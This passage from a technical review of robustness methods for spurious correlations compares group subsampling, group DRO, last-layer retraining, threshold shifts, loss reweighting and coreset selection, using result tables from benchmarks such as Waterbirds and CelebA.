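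Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI, where it beats group subsampling by 9 points. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling leaves only about 9,000 of MultiNLI's training examples, which may be too few.

Group subsampling was also the only method that hardly needed regularisation. This fits the theory for linear models, where discarding examples, unlike weighting them, can change the maximum-margin classifier because it usually removes some of the examples nearest the boundary. The subsampled networks also stayed accurate during long training runs, while the reweighted ones often peaked early and then got worse.

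Like a subsampled network, a reweighted network that stops training early misses part of the majority data. Reweighting here means drawing the rarer examples more often, so a short run repeats the minority images many times before it has drawn every majority image. After three passes over Waterbirds, the length of the best reweighted run, a network has trained on only about 64% of the landbirds on land.

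Classes can be balanced without group labels, but discarding data to do so is riskier than discarding it to balance groups. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes means discarding 70% of the landbirds, which would leave about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CivilComments, class subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of only 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling, although LaBonte and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments on network size, got some of their best results by discarding part of the larger class.

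### Retraining the last layer or moving the threshold

With subsampling, a network learns to classify hair or birds from a small fraction of the data. Sagawa and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by calling for methods that could use both a large network and all the training data. One approach is to treat the last layer separately from the rest of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of them.

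Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, asked whether poor worst-group accuracy comes from the features or the last layer. They trained networks by ERM, then tested two corrections that leave the features unchanged. One retrains only the last layer, for example on subsampled groups. The other keeps the whole network fixed and adjusts the classification threshold separately for each value of the spurious attribute.

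For an example of the second correction, suppose a network labels a bird "waterbird" when its score is above 0, and gives these typical scores:

| Background | Landbird | Waterbird | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Water | 2 | 6 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0, the network classifies every image by its background. But on either background, waterbirds score higher than landbirds, so a threshold of 4 for water backgrounds and −4 for land backgrounds classifies every image correctly. Menon and colleagues found similar consistent shifts between groups in the scores of real networks. Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training, and with them larger networks could have lower worst-group error.

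A practical disadvantage of group-specific thresholds is that the background of every new image must be identified before the network can classify it, whereas a retrained last layer needs only the image.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed the first correction into a method called deep feature reweighting:

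1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a random subset of the validation data in which all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores most of the features. It is needed because the balanced subset is small. For Waterbirds, the subset has about 530 images, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. Without a penalty, the last layer could interpolate the subset, and the original problem could return on a smaller scale.

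The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The figures for subsampling and group DRO, which train the whole network, come from Idrissi and colleagues and from the 2019 experiments.

| Dataset | ERM: worst group | New last layer: worst group | Subsampling: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | ERM: average | New last layer: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
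| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | – | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 4 points. It beat subsampling on all three datasets that have results for both methods, by the most on MultiNLI. We would expect this if balanced data are needed mainly for the last layer and the features benefit from all the data.

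The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it trains on validation examples that the others use only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone with group labels for validation data should use them to improve the model too. Their method also has only one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty.

Retraining should use data the network has not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training data, even with balanced groups. Memorisation is a plausible reason. The network has already fitted its training examples, so the features it computes for them may contain details that identify individual images, and a last layer retrained on those features can rely on the same details again.

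### What the features contain

A new last layer can only combine features that the network already computes, so its success shows that networks trained by ERM represent the core feature even when they make little use of it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this directly by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and testing them on images of birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

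| Training images with the matching background | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| None (all birds on grey) | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network's training data included no birds on the wrong background, and when tested on such images it misclassified most of the worst group. But it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on images with grey backgrounds.

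These networks all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so the good features may come more from pretraining than from training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from random weights, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture below. The label depended on the lower picture, and the digit was the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer fitted to balanced data predicted the lower picture's class almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits.

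When the digit always matched the label, the original networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A new last layer still reached high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had earlier used similar images to show that networks can ignore a complex feature completely. The retraining results show that a feature with no influence on a network's predictions can still be present in its representation, although a simple enough shortcut can largely prevent this.

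Retraining the last layer also has limits on ImageNet, where networks often classify objects by texture instead of shape. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, a standard ResNet-50 classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Much of the reliance on texture must therefore lie in the earlier layers.

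These findings show that a network can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions in Waterbirds even if it has learned to recognise birds. For pretrained networks at least, the main problem is how much weight the last layer gives to each feature. Theories of linear models with fixed features, such as the one by Sagawa and colleagues, may therefore be more relevant to deep networks than they first appear.

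### Group balance and weights in the held-out data

Retraining the last layer can also help when the held-out data are not balanced by group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports large gains even when only a small proportion of these data came from the worst group. The method used group labels only to choose settings.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found strong evidence that the gains come mainly from better group balance in the held-out set, and that two recent methods without group labels work by balancing the groups indirectly. They had first suspected that held-out examples lead to a better last layer because they are less affected by neural collapse, in which a network trained for a long time gives all the training examples of a class almost the same features.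 Their experiments did not support this idea.

Balancing the classes can increase a minority group's share of the data. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, but 2.9% after the blond and non-blond classes are given equal shares. Another method gives more weight to held-out examples on which the original network has a high loss, many of which belong to minority groups.

Weighting the loss can work in the last layer because the layer often cannot fit all the held-out examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for two imbalanced classes. Let π be the minority class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For squared error and Gaussian features, the weight on each minority example that minimises the higher of the two class errors is

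R + (R − 1) · δ/(2π − δ), where R = (1 − π)/π

The usual weight is R, the ratio of the class sizes. If the minority's share is 20% and there are five examples per feature, R is 4, but the best weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. With fewer examples per feature, the best weight is higher. Once the number of features per example (δ) reaches twice the minority's share (2π), no weight is large enough to make the two errors equal.

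In this setting, weighting also beats discarding data. With class centres 4 standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling. This is consistent with the 2020 results, in which the large models could fit every example and weights had little or no effect. Subsampling is the better choice when a model interpolates, but when it cannot interpolate, weighting has the advantage of using all the data.

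Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on pretrained networks. Two or three directions accounted for 99% of the variation in the features, so they used that number in place of the full number of features. With 20 examples for retraining, the corrected weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual one, though it did not exactly match the best weight on CelebA. The 99% cutoff is a rule of thumb, and the study covers imbalanced classes, not groups with a spurious feature.

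The methods differ in the group labels they need:

| Method | Training data | Held-out data | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | All examples | To choose settings | None |
| Group-specific thresholds | None | To set the thresholds | Spurious attribute of every input |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | None | To fit the layer and choose the penalty | None |
| Last layer retrained on balanced classes | None | To choose settings | None |

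Group subsampling loses less worst-group accuracy than other methods when the held-out data have no group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points, the smallest drop of the seven methods.

### Choosing a small training set by difficulty

People also discard data to save computation. In coreset selection, they look for a small subset that trains a network almost as well as the full dataset. Most methods score examples by difficulty and keep, for instance, the hardest. These methods do not use group labels, so they may accidentally remove minority examples or raise their share.

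Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues tested this on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025). One of their scores measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after training on 40% of the data, selected by this score or at random. The balanced selections are as balanced as the number of minority examples allows.

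| Dataset | Random | Random, balanced by group | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

On Waterbirds, the hardest examples include many birds on the wrong background, so keeping them weakens the spurious correlation, while keeping the easiest examples strengthens it. Choosing hard examples improves robustness less consistently than Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude. The hardest examples beat a random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On CelebA, the easiest examples did twice as well as the hardest.

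By contrast, scores based on an image's distance from typical images in a pretrained network's feature space were almost useless for identifying minority examples on the more realistic datasets. Selecting examples by these scores was therefore less likely to accidentally strengthen a spurious correlation.

Very small selections of hard examples often failed. The hardest 2% of Waterbirds, for instance, contained the weakest spurious correlation but led to very low worst-group accuracy. Even when group labels were used to give every selection the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest within each group did worse than choosing at random. The hardest examples include wrong labels and very unusual images, and leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy for the smallest selections. Balancing the groups is therefore not enough if the few remaining examples do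 not represent the rest of their group well.
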